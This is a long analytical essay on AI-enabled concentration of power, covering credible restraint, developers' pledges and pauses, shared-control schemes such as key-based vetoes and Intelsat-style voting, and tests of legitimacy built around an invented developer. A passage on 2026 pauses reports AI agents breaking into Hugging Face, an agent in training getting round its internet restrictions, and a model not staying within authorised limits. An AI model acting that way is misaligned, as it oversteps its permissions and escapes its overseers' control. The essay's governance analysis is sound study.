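The premise that everyone is racing is doubtful too. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously behaving as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that almost the whole story of such a race comes from people linked to the United States. They add that China may start racing if Americans keep repeating that story. A developer that says it can't hold back because of China should therefore have better evidence that China is racing.

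### Why a signal that costs 10 proves little

Katzke and Futerman want states to stop before anyone has an advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States, if it is going to get one anyway, could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling" them. They aren't certain that such an advantage is possible, but think that fear of one could start a war.

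Their proposals mostly concern the government, but private developers face the same suspicion. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers linked it to American state power. Foreign governments might see Halden as acting for the state even if it had never taken an order from a minister.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why a promise not to use the advantage is especially hard to believe. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made enormously rich and powerful. The second, the type shift problem, is that the people who made the promise may change their minds or leave office.

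One way to make a promise more believable is to accept a cost. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds, for which the examples here are invented:

| Kind of cost | When Halden pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | It closes a profitable laboratory |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | It pays for foreign inspectors every year |
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its promise | It stakes its reputation on a public pledge |
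| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps its promise | It leaves a deposit with a third party |

Suppose dominating the world is worth 1,000 to an aggressive company and nothing to a restrained one. Outsiders will attack any company that does not prove its restraint, and either company would lose 100 if attacked. Each can offer proof by giving up 10 immediately.

| | Gives up 10 | Refuses and suffers an attack |
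|---|---|---|
| Restrained company | −10 | −100 |
| Aggressive company | 1,000 − 10 = 990 | −100 |

Both companies pay, so outsiders learn nothing from the payment. The aggressive company is especially keen to pay because doing so gives it time to take over the world. Raising the price doesn't help, because the restrained company would rather face an attack than pay more than 100, while the aggressive company would pay up to 1,100. Patell and Guest prove more generally that sunk costs can't separate the two types, and instalment costs fail for the same reason.

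A large enough penalty for breaking the promise can make it credible even though outsiders still can't tell which type of company they are dealing with. If the aggressive company would gain 1,000 by breaking its promise, a penalty of 10 still leaves it 990 better off, but a penalty of 1,000 or more leaves it with nothing to gain. A deposit that the company forfeits if it breaks the promise must be at least as large. In one unusual case, a penalty does reveal the aggressive type, because that company would rather fight at once than make the promise and let a rival catch up while its advantage goes unused.

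Loss of reputation is unlikely to be a penalty of that size. Voters may not punish a government for breaking its word to an enemy, especially if they benefit. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by refusing to make later deals, but a state with a decisive advantage may no longer need them.

The type shift problem also limits how credible restraint can be. If a rival would lose 1,000 by being trampled and 100 by starting a war, Patell and Guest's model implies that it should hold off only if the chance that the restrained state turns aggressive is at most 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10%. If that chance is 1% each year, the cumulative chance passes 10% in the eleventh year.

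### Measures that might bind

Most of the measures a government could begin immediately are modest. Diplomats can give assurances, which are easy to give, though regular meetings would help other countries notice if American aims were changing. Officials could appoint people with a record of restraint. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into an AI's model specification, the document that sets out how it should behave. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike, though it would have to word the requirement carefully. A 2014 bill that never passed defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An attack by AI might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

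Patell and Guest also describe three more speculative mechanisms:

* **Escrow.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked somebody, the host could seize or destroy them. The attacker might try to take the chips back by force, so the host would have to act quickly.
* **Active shields.** Engineers could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. These would have to make up much of the arsenal, and neither side could be able to fool their sensors.
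* **Automatic degradation.** A first strike could trigger the loss of the attacker's own assets, for instance by cutting the power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar structure, since UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A false alarm could be disastrous.

The most reassuring option would be a foreclosure guarantee, which makes trampling others impossible instead of just deterring it. The AI could either lack the dangerous abilities or refuse to use them, even when its operator asks. But developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and foreign inspectors would have to check the systems they know about and confirm that there are no secret ones. An AI that refuses to design weapons might still do ordinary science that leads to them, or help build a successor that lacks the guarantee. A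 method for permanently locking in good principles could also be used to lock in bad ones.

Patell and Guest think credible restraint would take both technical breakthroughs and a great deal of policy work if adversaries are sure that the United States will get a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Restraint is easier to demonstrate if adversaries doubt either point or expect to catch up, because the United States then has to reassure them only enough to prevent a war until the situation changes.

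Promising not to threaten other countries' survival is a sensible standard for preventing war but a low one for protecting freedom. A government could keep that promise while dictating other countries' tax policy, and the promise does not protect the government's own citizens. Halden could likewise promise never to destroy Norway and still decide who governed it.

### What the companies have promised

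OpenAI made a more specific promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

This promise would reduce racing if OpenAI kept it, but it applies when OpenAI is behind, so it does not restrain a winner. OpenAI also decides whether a rival's values are good enough, and its founders had worried in 2017 that Hassabis might create a dictatorship. Another line in the Charter would apply if OpenAI won. It commits the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but OpenAI would again decide what counts. In Patell and Guest's terms, both promises tie the company's hands with little more than its reputation.

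Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

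That may well be true, and a company that admits it has changed its mind is behaving better than one that quietly breaks its word. But the change shows how little a promise binds a company that can cancel it when it becomes burdensome. The new condition's one merit is that it still leaves room for a pause when Anthropic is well ahead, which is when a company's restraint matters most to everyone else. But Anthropic would decide for itself whether its lead was large enough.

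Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, it said in *Path to Astra* that it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that date. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

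OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training had got round its internet restrictions. It said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. According to the Associated Press, it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

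These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop, but they are much weaker evidence of what either company would do with a decisive advantage. The companies paused because they could not fully control or contain their systems. A developer that wanted to rule the world would do the same, since it would need an AI that follows its instructions. The pauses were also sunk costs, which an aggressive company would accept as readily as a restrained one. And each company decided for itself when to stop and how safe was safe enough to resume.

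### Restraint that removes control

Restraint changes the verdict on Halden only if it leaves the company without control over other people.

Halden could most easily have avoided such control by stopping after the fourth week. It might then have had a strong product and a worried rival, but not the ability to overrule everyone. This would not have made the world safe from the rival, but Halden would not have seized anything.

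After the sixth week, Halden would have to destroy its advantage, much as the chemist could burn her notes. Deleting the system would not be enough if Halden kept the computers and the method, because it could rebuild the system in another six weeks. Outsiders would need some way to check that Halden couldn't do this.

Letting the rival catch up would also end Halden's sole control, but the nurse would then face a second company that could overrule her. The two companies might restrain each other, or they might agree to divide the world between them, so for her this form of restraint mostly postpones the question.

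Deposits and automatic penalties fall in between. If a foreign host could destroy the chips Halden depends on before Halden could stop it, Halden's orders would stand only as long as the host allowed, and Halden would have much less control. If Halden could easily replace the chips, the penalty would just make domination more expensive.

Halden keeps its control if it offers only a promise, a pause or a rule that it can rewrite. Similarly, the colonel outside the palace would not undo his coup by swearing never to give an order. His oath may make an order less likely, which matters to the people who would have to obey. A commitment of this kind can also give Halden time, but the time is useful only if Halden uses it to give somebody else the power to say no.

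## Sharing control with others

Whether sharing removes Halden's option to dominate depends on what Halden shares. It could pay every household an income and let every hospital use its system, but if it gave none of them the power to block its decisions, it could still overrule them all.

| What Halden shares | What other people get | Could Halden still dominate them? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Money, medicines, cheap energy | Yes |
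| Access | Use of the system, on Halden's terms | Yes, if it can cut them off or keep a better version for itself |
| Ownership | Part of the profits | Yes, unless the shares carry enough votes |
| Votes | A say in what the system does | It depends on the voting rule |
| Vetoes or keys | The ability to stop the system | No, if the veto works whatever Halden does |
| The technology | Their own copy of the system | No, if they can run it and keep up, but they might then dominate people without a copy |

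Sharing benefits makes the nurse in Lagos richer, but Halden can stop the payments. Sharing access to the AI helps her more, because people with good advice are harder to fool. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that if only a small group can consult a superintelligent AI, everyone else may struggle to hold that group to account. But access gives her little protection against Halden if Halden can switch it off.

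### Why a share is not control

Suppose Halden keeps 51% of the votes on its board and gives 49% to a foreign government, and the board decides everything by simple majority. The government has no power, because its votes can never change a result.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a member's vote is decisive. It is calculated by listing every combination of members that would win a vote, then counting how many of those combinations would lose without each member. Suppose Halden has 50 votes, the government 49 and a charity 1, and a decision needs more than 50.

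| Winning combination | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| Halden and the government | 99 | Both |
| Halden and the charity | 51 | Both |
| All three | 100 | Halden only |

Halden is decisive in three combinations and the others in one each, so the index gives Halden three-fifths of the power and the other two a fifth each. The government has 49 times as many votes as the charity but no more power. Halden has one vote fewer than in the first example and can no longer act alone. However, the index counts every combination equally, so it doesn't account for alliances. If the charity always votes with Halden, the government is powerless again.

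Companies can also sell shares without selling control. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a company with three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. Bostrom chose these numbers only as an illustration, but under them Halden could sell 99.9% of its stock as lowest-class shares, keep the other 0.1% as highest-class shares, and still have just over half the votes.

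A veto protects its holder better than a minority vote does, and engineers could build one into the hardware. Bostrom suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys, which they would use to send regular messages to the data centres. The data centres run only while enough messages arrive. If nine countries have keys and the data centres need four messages, any six countries can shut them down by staying silent. Those six could stop Halden but not give it orders, which is enough to prevent it from dominating them. But this works only if Halden has no other data centres and cannot bypass the key requirement, so someone would have to check both.

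### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

A developer that already has a decisive advantage has little to gain by giving others a veto. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want rivals to agree to share control while each still thinks it might lose. They call this opportunity a veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing rules without knowing one's own position.

They argue that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. As Bostrom also noted, each extra bit of wealth or territory is worth less than the last. To put numbers on this, suppose that the value of a share is its square root, so that having everything is worth 1:

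- A guaranteed 20% is worth √0.20, or about 0.45.
- A 20% chance of everything is worth 0.20 × 1, or 0.20.

By this measure, a guaranteed fifth is worth more than twice as much as the gamble, and even a guaranteed 4% would be as good. Once the country has won, however, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and keeping a fifth is worth 0.45, so it no longer has a selfish reason to share.

The reason fades before the race is over. The same formula gives the largest share that a leader would give up for a guarantee of the rest, and the smallest share that its only rival would accept:

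| Leader's chance of winning | Most the leader would give up | Least the rival would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 36% | 4% |
| 95% | About 10% | 0.25% |
| 100% | Nothing | Nothing |

Halden and its rival can make a deal at every stage except the last, but the later they make it, the less the rival can expect to get. Halden's directors should therefore negotiate before the climb begins, when they may still be unsure that they will win.

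The square root formula, if anything, understates how much people dislike risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume considerably more risk aversion. But those guidelines are about money, and the argument fails for anyone who values the last fifth of the world as much as the first. Bostrom notes that many actors care about their position relative to others, a desire that no amount of wealth can satisfy. A director who wants to be the most powerful person alive might well prefer the gamble.

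A 20% share of the world's wealth is also easier to guarantee than a 20% share of its power. As the board with a 51% shareholder shows, a fifth of the votes can give no control at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of a deal between the United States and China avoids this problem because the winner would respect the loser's sovereignty as well as share the benefits, so the loser would control its own affairs instead of getting a small vote on everyone's. The loser would still have to rely on the winner's word unless the winner were unable to break its promise.

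### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to share control of a technology that it alone possessed. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would have "managerial control or ownership" of all potentially dangerous atomic activities (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*). He also wanted "immediate, swift and sure punishment" for states that broke the agreement, according to a cable home from Australia's external affairs minister (Evatt, *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*). No state could veto its own punishment, and The Spectator (1946) observed that every state would have to surrender sovereign rights to the authority.

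The Soviet Union made a counter-proposal within days. In a telegram, the American diplomat Smith (1946) reported that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The two governments disagreed about who should take the first risk. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* unkindly describes the Americans as wanting intrusive inspections in return for a "pinky promise" to give up their own bombs eventually. Gromyko's plan would have made the Americans disarm early and trust that nobody else was building a bomb.

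Giving up the veto would also have been a much larger sacrifice for the Soviet Union than for the United States, because the Americans could expect most members to side with them. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted repeatedly, like the government with 49% of Halden's votes. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who applauded Baruch's speech privately called the clause "unrealistic". The American report on which Baruch based his plan had been less severe. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

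A better clause might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that its failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 the American government had given up any hope it had of international control. Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The talks had effectively failed by the end of 1946, though diplomats kept negotiating until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957.

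Because neither government clearly wanted the agreement, its failure is poor evidence that shared control can't work. It is better evidence about timing, since the Americans made their offer after they had won the race, when the Soviet Union had good reason to suspect a trick. The Americans still had some reason to share control, because they expected others to build a bomb eventually. Halden would have less reason after its climb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little once a state can strike back after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. A latecomer to AI might therefore never be safe, even though a latecomer to nuclear weapons can deter a state that has thousands of bombs with only a few hundred of its own.

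### Votes weighted by telephone calls

A more successful American offer led several countries to found Intelsat in 1964. This international organisation built and owned a global satellite communications network. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win friends in developing countries and needed other states to allow ground stations on their territory. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose Intelsat as a model for developing artificial general intelligence.

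Members had votes in proportion to their expected use of the system, which Intelsat estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5%, so it could decide ordinary matters alone. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American ones. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days.

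Those percentages look arbitrary until one sees who held the other votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them and the Europeans had the remaining 31.4%. If each group voted as a bloc, the Banzhaf index would give:

| Kind of decision | United States | Europeans | Canada, Japan and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All the power | None | None |
| Important | One-half | One-half | None |
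| Important, after 60 days, where the lower requirement applied | Three-fifths | One-fifth | One-fifth |

The Europeans could therefore delay some decisions but not block them, because after 60 days the Americans could turn to the other three. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously, so formal power only partly explains the outcomes. New agreements in 1973 limited the United States to 40% of the votes and provided for Intelsat to take over management from the American company that had been running it.

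MacAskill developed the model further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States and eight allies would found the project. With 52% of the votes, the United States could still decide most matters alone, but decisions about the AI's basic goals or its deployment would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the AI's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and divide them among the founders, at least six of whom would have to agree to decrypt them.

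These locks matter more than the 52% because they could stop the United States from taking over the project. They are the least tested part of the plan. Once the founders have decrypted the weights to run the system, whoever controls the building might be able to copy the weights. The original Intelsat never had to restrain a member that could overpower the rest. MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage.

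Intelsat's process would also be too slow for a hard takeoff. Its members took two years to reach even a provisional agreement, which MacAskill and Hadshar consider fast. The 60-day wait before the lower requirement applies is longer than Halden's entire climb.

### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom's proposal, open global investment, could start sooner because it uses existing companies and property laws. One or more AI companies would sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, including rivals of their home countries. The home governments would regulate the companies but promise not to confiscate them. To make that promise more believable, the companies could put some of their data centres abroad, as a kind of escrow.

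Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership of an AI company would be fairer than a national project, though people often assume a national project is more democratic. The United States has only 4.2% of the world's population, so an American government project would exclude everyone else from ownership and influence. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. A national project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans had an equal stake, while he thinks worldwide share ownership might score 0.90 to 0.92. Rival states would also have less reason to sabotage a company they partly owned.

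Both scores are close to complete inequality. The richest 1% of people own almost half the world's wealth, and Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have very little influence. He replies that they would have even less under most realistic alternatives, and that governments or charities could buy shares for them. This is a reasonable defence of the proposal as an improvement, but it does not show that the nurse in Lagos would have any control over Halden, because her pension fund might own a few shares with one vote each while the founders kept the shares with a thousand votes each.

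The comparison also measures how unequal people's stakes are, not whether anyone can stop the company. A million small shareholders who have never met can rarely stop it. The host government can, which is why Bostrom expects the company and the government to check each other. But he concedes that the faster AI advances, the more the outcome will depend on the particular people in charge. Halden's shareholders might not hold a meeting during its six weeks. Bostrom intends the arrangement mainly for the period before full superintelligence, so it might help prevent a few people from gaining a decisive advantage. He does not claim that it could govern such an advantage once it existed.

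### A coalition can seize power too

All three designs would leave some people with no share of control. If three farmers fence off the village common together, each can stop the other two from cheating, but the rest of the village still loses its grazing. Similarly, a group of countries with a decisive advantage could overrule everyone else just as Halden could. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence might become a world government in all but name, even if several governments ran it.

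MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition of democracies to a single country, because the other members can resist if one turns authoritarian. They also prefer it to a global democracy, partly because they doubt that the United States would agree to one. More controversially, they argue that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number with a say by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to the whole world multiplies it by only about ten. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

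These are good reasons to expect a coalition to govern better than a dictator, but they don't give it authority over outsiders. In the argument about numbers, representation is a way to bring in more moral views, and adding people beyond the first hundred million may indeed bring in few new ones. But the nurse wants a say because the decisions affect her life, whether or not her opinions are original. Some people outside the coalition do support strongmen, but others have spent their lives opposing them.

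The 2026 plan tries to treat outsiders decently by offering countries that stop training the most advanced models cheap but restricted access to the AI, a promise not to use it to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the equity. They would share 10% of the equity, half divided equally between countries and half according to population. Nigeria would get roughly 0.2% if nearly every country qualified, but only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board. Countries that refused to stop would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill admits that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to avoid one nation deciding everything.

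A coalition may be a lesser evil, but that does not authorise it to rule. Even the large coalition that Hanson imagined in 2008 could consent only for its own members. What a coalition can do to outsiders matters more than its size. If nine countries agree to limit their own AI projects and give outsiders keys that can stop the shared system, they seize nothing, even though they are a small minority. If 150 countries build an AI that can overrule the other 40 and keep that ability to themselves, they have jointly seized power over those 40.

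### Too many copies

Giving everyone the technology would leave nobody outside, but more owners mean more chances for one of them to do something terrible, which is the argument for a single enforcer. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that even if a project were limited to a few countries, keeping the technology from spreading would be hard, if not impossible, and that this alone might make the project undesirable.

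The objection is strong against handing out copies but much weaker against sharing control of one system. Suppose nine countries each have their own copy, and each has a 1% chance of misusing it in a given year. If the risks are independent, there is about a 9% chance that at least one country misuses its copy that year. If the nine share one system that needs six keys to run, a reckless government can't use it unless five others join in. A thief would also have to steal six keys instead of one copy.

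However, any four countries can withhold their keys and stop the system from doing something useful, such as designing a vaccine during an epidemic. Requiring fewer keys makes deadlock less likely but misuse easier. The project could use different rules for different tasks, with few keys for medicine and many for weapons, but someone would have to decide which tasks count as medicine.

MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that a project under shared control might also share many of its technologies, to avoid concentrating power, while restricting a small class that make attack much easier than defence. This largely answers the objection to secrecy if the dangerous class is small and easy to recognise. But if a general system can produce a weapon as readily as a vaccine, the project would have to control what people ask the system to do, which would give whoever runs the project considerable power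 over them.

### Partners and allies

Halden might accept all of this and invite five other companies to hold keys. It would naturally choose companies that it trusts and that share its outlook. It would have formally given up control, but if the five always agree with it, the nurse is no better off.

The United States chose its partners in much the same way. Within a month of the 1962 law that started the satellite project, it had decided not to negotiate through the UN or with developing countries, because it expected those countries to want one vote per nation. It also insisted on including Japan, Canada and Australia to counterbalance the Europeans. AI companies choose their investors too, and Bostrom observes that private companies can rely on people "hand-picked" for supporting their vision.

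Choosing partners does not by itself make the sharing a sham. Somebody has to start, and a small group can agree before it is too late. The Europeans also had real bargaining power, because the Americans needed their cooperation and everybody expected America's technological lead to shrink. They bargained as a bloc and won a promise to renegotiate, and the United States eventually lost its majority as a result.

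A chosen partner shares Halden's power if it can refuse Halden something important and still keep its key. Suppose the system needs six of nine keys and Halden has three. If three other holders depend on Halden for money or computing power, Halden in effect controls the six keys it needs. Those three holders are allies, since they add to Halden's power and can't safely withdraw their support. If parliaments and foreign governments appoint the other six holders, and Halden can neither dismiss nor ruin them, Halden needs the agreement of at least three of them. People whom no keyholder represents may still have no protection.

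Before its climb, Halden needs chips, electricity, staff and permission to build, so the people it invites to share control can bargain for real vetoes. After the sixth week it needs none of these from anyone, and a government that rejects its terms may get nothing.

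## Tests for judging a developer

Before Halden invites anyone to share control, people could fairly ask who allowed it to build the system at all. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of talking about respect for democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. The accusation seems to need these steps:

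1. Building superintelligence exposes everyone to a grave danger.
2. Nobody may expose other people to a grave danger without their consent.
3. Most people have not consented.
4. Companies that build it therefore wrong most people.

The second step is too strong. Anyone who drives to work exposes pedestrians to some risk of death without asking them. Most people accept this because the risk from each driver is tiny, many pedestrians also drive, and all of them can vote for the politicians who set the speed limits. A company that builds superintelligence can't give the same reasons if the chance of catastrophe is close to the 15% that Roussel and colleagues assumed. The step is more plausible if it covers only grave dangers that people can neither vote on nor escape.

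A company might answer the third step by pointing to the huge number of people who use its chatbot every week. But few of those users know what the company's next system might be able to do, and some use the chatbot only because they would fall behind at work without it.

People can also accept the danger of an AI system without agreeing to be ruled by its developer. Even if everyone on Earth accepted the risk that Halden's system would kill them, they would not have agreed to let Halden overrule their parliaments.

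*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text of a statement that campaigners launched in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and until there is "strong public buy-in". Halden could meet the first condition, because its superintelligence is safe and controllable. Only the second condition would stand in its way, and the statement does not specify whose buy-in is needed or how to measure it.

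### Whose consent, and by what procedure

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll in which 64% of 2,000 American adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The institute was campaigning for a ban when it commissioned the poll, but Roussel and colleagues write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the 64% figure.

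The campaigners overstate what the poll found. Hardin quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He appears to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". But 64% and 5% add up to 69%, so nearly a third of the respondents chose neither position, and some of them may have had no firm opinion. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that developers had not been "asking humanity if this is OK" and said that the institute had, but it had asked only Americans, who are about 4% of humanity.

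The poll still weakens a company's claim to public support. Respondents' main reasons for not developing advanced AI concerned human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. When the pollsters asked who should decide how the technology develops, international scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a very close second. Scientists could say whether a system is safe, but they have no more authority than Halden to decide who should rule with it.

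A poll can show that people object, but it can't authorise anything. Respondents answer in minutes, after reading a short description, and nobody has to obey the result. *Crossed Wires*, a column in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, argues for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity. That would let people campaign and hear objections before voting. But a developer with a very persuasive AI could influence the vote. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* imagines a measure that passes with 58% of the vote after its supporters fill thousands of online forums with invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers. Halden would therefore have to hold its vote before the climb.

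A fair worldwide vote would have problems too. Norway has about 0.07% of the world's population, so every Norwegian could vote against Halden without noticeably changing the result. National majorities also outvote minorities, but those minorities usually have courts to protect them and can hope to win the next vote. Without those protections, a majority's consent can be dangerous. A worldwide vote in the 1980s might well have approved a plan to "cure" gay people against their will. People therefore need to know which powers they are granting and have a way to take them back.

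Approval by a single state is easier to obtain. The US Congress, for example, could pass a law that lets Halden build its system. Congress can accept risks for Americans, within constitutional limits, but Nigerians did not elect it. *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, warns that the United States, China or both may be building a cage for the rest of humanity, even if their AI stays under control.

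An American law would make Halden's work legal in America and might make it legitimate towards Americans, but it would not authorise Halden to overrule the nurse in Lagos. States also affect foreigners without asking them, for instance when they raise interest rates or burn coal. But foreign governments can usually respond with their own policies, whereas Nigeria could not respond to a decisive advantage.

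A more realistic standard than individual consent is that each population whose decisions a developer could overrule should have a say through representatives it can replace. Those representatives must know what the developer is building and be able to refuse. Nobody can get separate consent from eight billion people, and requiring it would let one person veto a cure for cancer. People under dictatorships would still have no say under the representative standard, because their rulers do not represent them.

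### Existing rules for legitimate power

Authorisation is only one part of legitimacy. Anthropic addressed others in the constitution that it published for its AI, Claude, in 2026. The document describes how Claude should behave, and it includes three questions for judging whether someone is gaining or using power legitimately:

| Question | Signs that the power is legitimate | Signs that it is not |
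|---|---|---|
| Process | The person wins an election or makes a better product | Fraud, coercion or getting round constitutional limits |
| Accountability | Courts, elections and a free press can check the power | The power escapes such checks |
| Transparency | The person acts openly | The person relies on concealment |

The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power even if Anthropic asks. But Anthropic wrote the document, can amend it, and trains the AI that would have to refuse.

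Halden would do well on the first question because it made a better product. That excuse is weaker once the winner can ignore the courts, which the second question covers. Halden would fail the second question because nobody can overrule it, and the third because it rose in secret. The three questions work best together, because a company could use fair methods to gain a power that nobody should have.

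Davidson and colleagues propose more specific rules to prevent coups. They want developers to ensure that AI systems used for research refuse to help anyone bypass security or give a new system a secret loyalty. The developer's security should hold even against its own senior executives. They also want developers to disclose how they use their computing power and to share their systems' capabilities with several independent parties. For governments, they suggest that official AI should not serve partisan interests, that armies should buy AI from more than one supplier, and that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

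Inspectors could check many of these rules without judging anyone's character. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards in the process of taking power, though not some others, such as government oversight. The rules are mainly meant to protect a country from a few of its own people, so a government could follow them all and still use its AI to dictate terms to another country, such as Nigeria.

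### Five tests

The following list is this reference's own synthesis of these proposals and of the arguments about control, restraint and sharing. An outsider should be able to look for evidence on each test:

1. **Declared aims.** What has the developer said it would do with a decisive advantage, and do its spending and contracts fit what it said?
2. **Who can stop it.** Can anyone outside the developer halt the project against its wishes, and could they still do so after a takeoff?
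3. **Who can inspect it.** Can outsiders examine unreleased systems, and may they publish what they find?
4. **Whether anyone can reverse the advantage.** Could others remove the developer's lead, or has it made its lead permanent?
5. **Whom it asked.** Did the people it could overrule have a chance to refuse before it gained the advantage?

Counting the tests a developer passes would be misleading, because a developer with admirable aims and excellent inspectors has still seized power if it deliberately made itself unstoppable without asking anyone. In practice, the second test therefore comes first. If outsiders can reliably stop a developer, it has not yet seized power, though it may be trying to. If they can't, the fifth test shows whether it had permission. The first test helps distinguish a deliberate seizure from an accident, though a developer that knew where its work was leading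 can't escape blame by declaring a different aim.

The third test provides evidence for the other four. A regulator and a judge should treat missing evidence differently. A judge should not convict a company of plotting just because its plans are secret. But a regulator who can't find out whether anyone can stop a project has good reason to pause it until someone shows they can stop it.

### Four invented developers

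Merrow is a secret project whose founder wants to govern the world and be obeyed. Lindgren publishes its code, broadcasts its board meetings and gives its AI impartial goals, but nobody outside the company can stop it. Tarn makes weather forecasts and accidentally discovers a method that gives it a decisive advantage. Nine days later it hands the only copy to its country's elected government. The fourth developer is a consortium of twelve states, each of which can shut down the system they are building together.

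| Test | Merrow | Lindgren | Tarn | The consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared aims | None in public | To benefit everyone | Better forecasts | To benefit its members |
| Who can stop it | Nobody | Nobody | The government, after nine days | Any member |
| Who can inspect it | Nobody | Anyone | The government | Any member |
| Can anyone reverse the advantage? | No | Only Lindgren | The government, if it chooses | Any member |
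| Whom did it ask? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody beforehand | Its members |

Merrow is attempting to seize power while it builds its system, and it succeeds when it gains its advantage. Merrow is the simplest case to judge, but its secrecy makes it the hardest to detect, since outsiders have almost no evidence for any of the tests. A regulator might notice only that a little-known company was buying an unusual number of chips.

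Lindgren has seized power too. People can watch its directors but can't stop them. Its openness makes it much less dangerous than Merrow, because critics can find mistakes in the code and the directors may listen to them. But once Lindgren has an advantage that nobody else can remove, its critics can only ask it to change course. It could avoid a seizure by giving people outside the company a veto before it gains that advantage.

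Tarn did not seize power when it made its discovery, because it neither aimed at dominance nor expected it. It spent nine days finding out what it had and arranging the handover, which seems reasonable. If it had kept the system for a year while its directors considered their options, it would have started to look like the chemist who hid her notebook.

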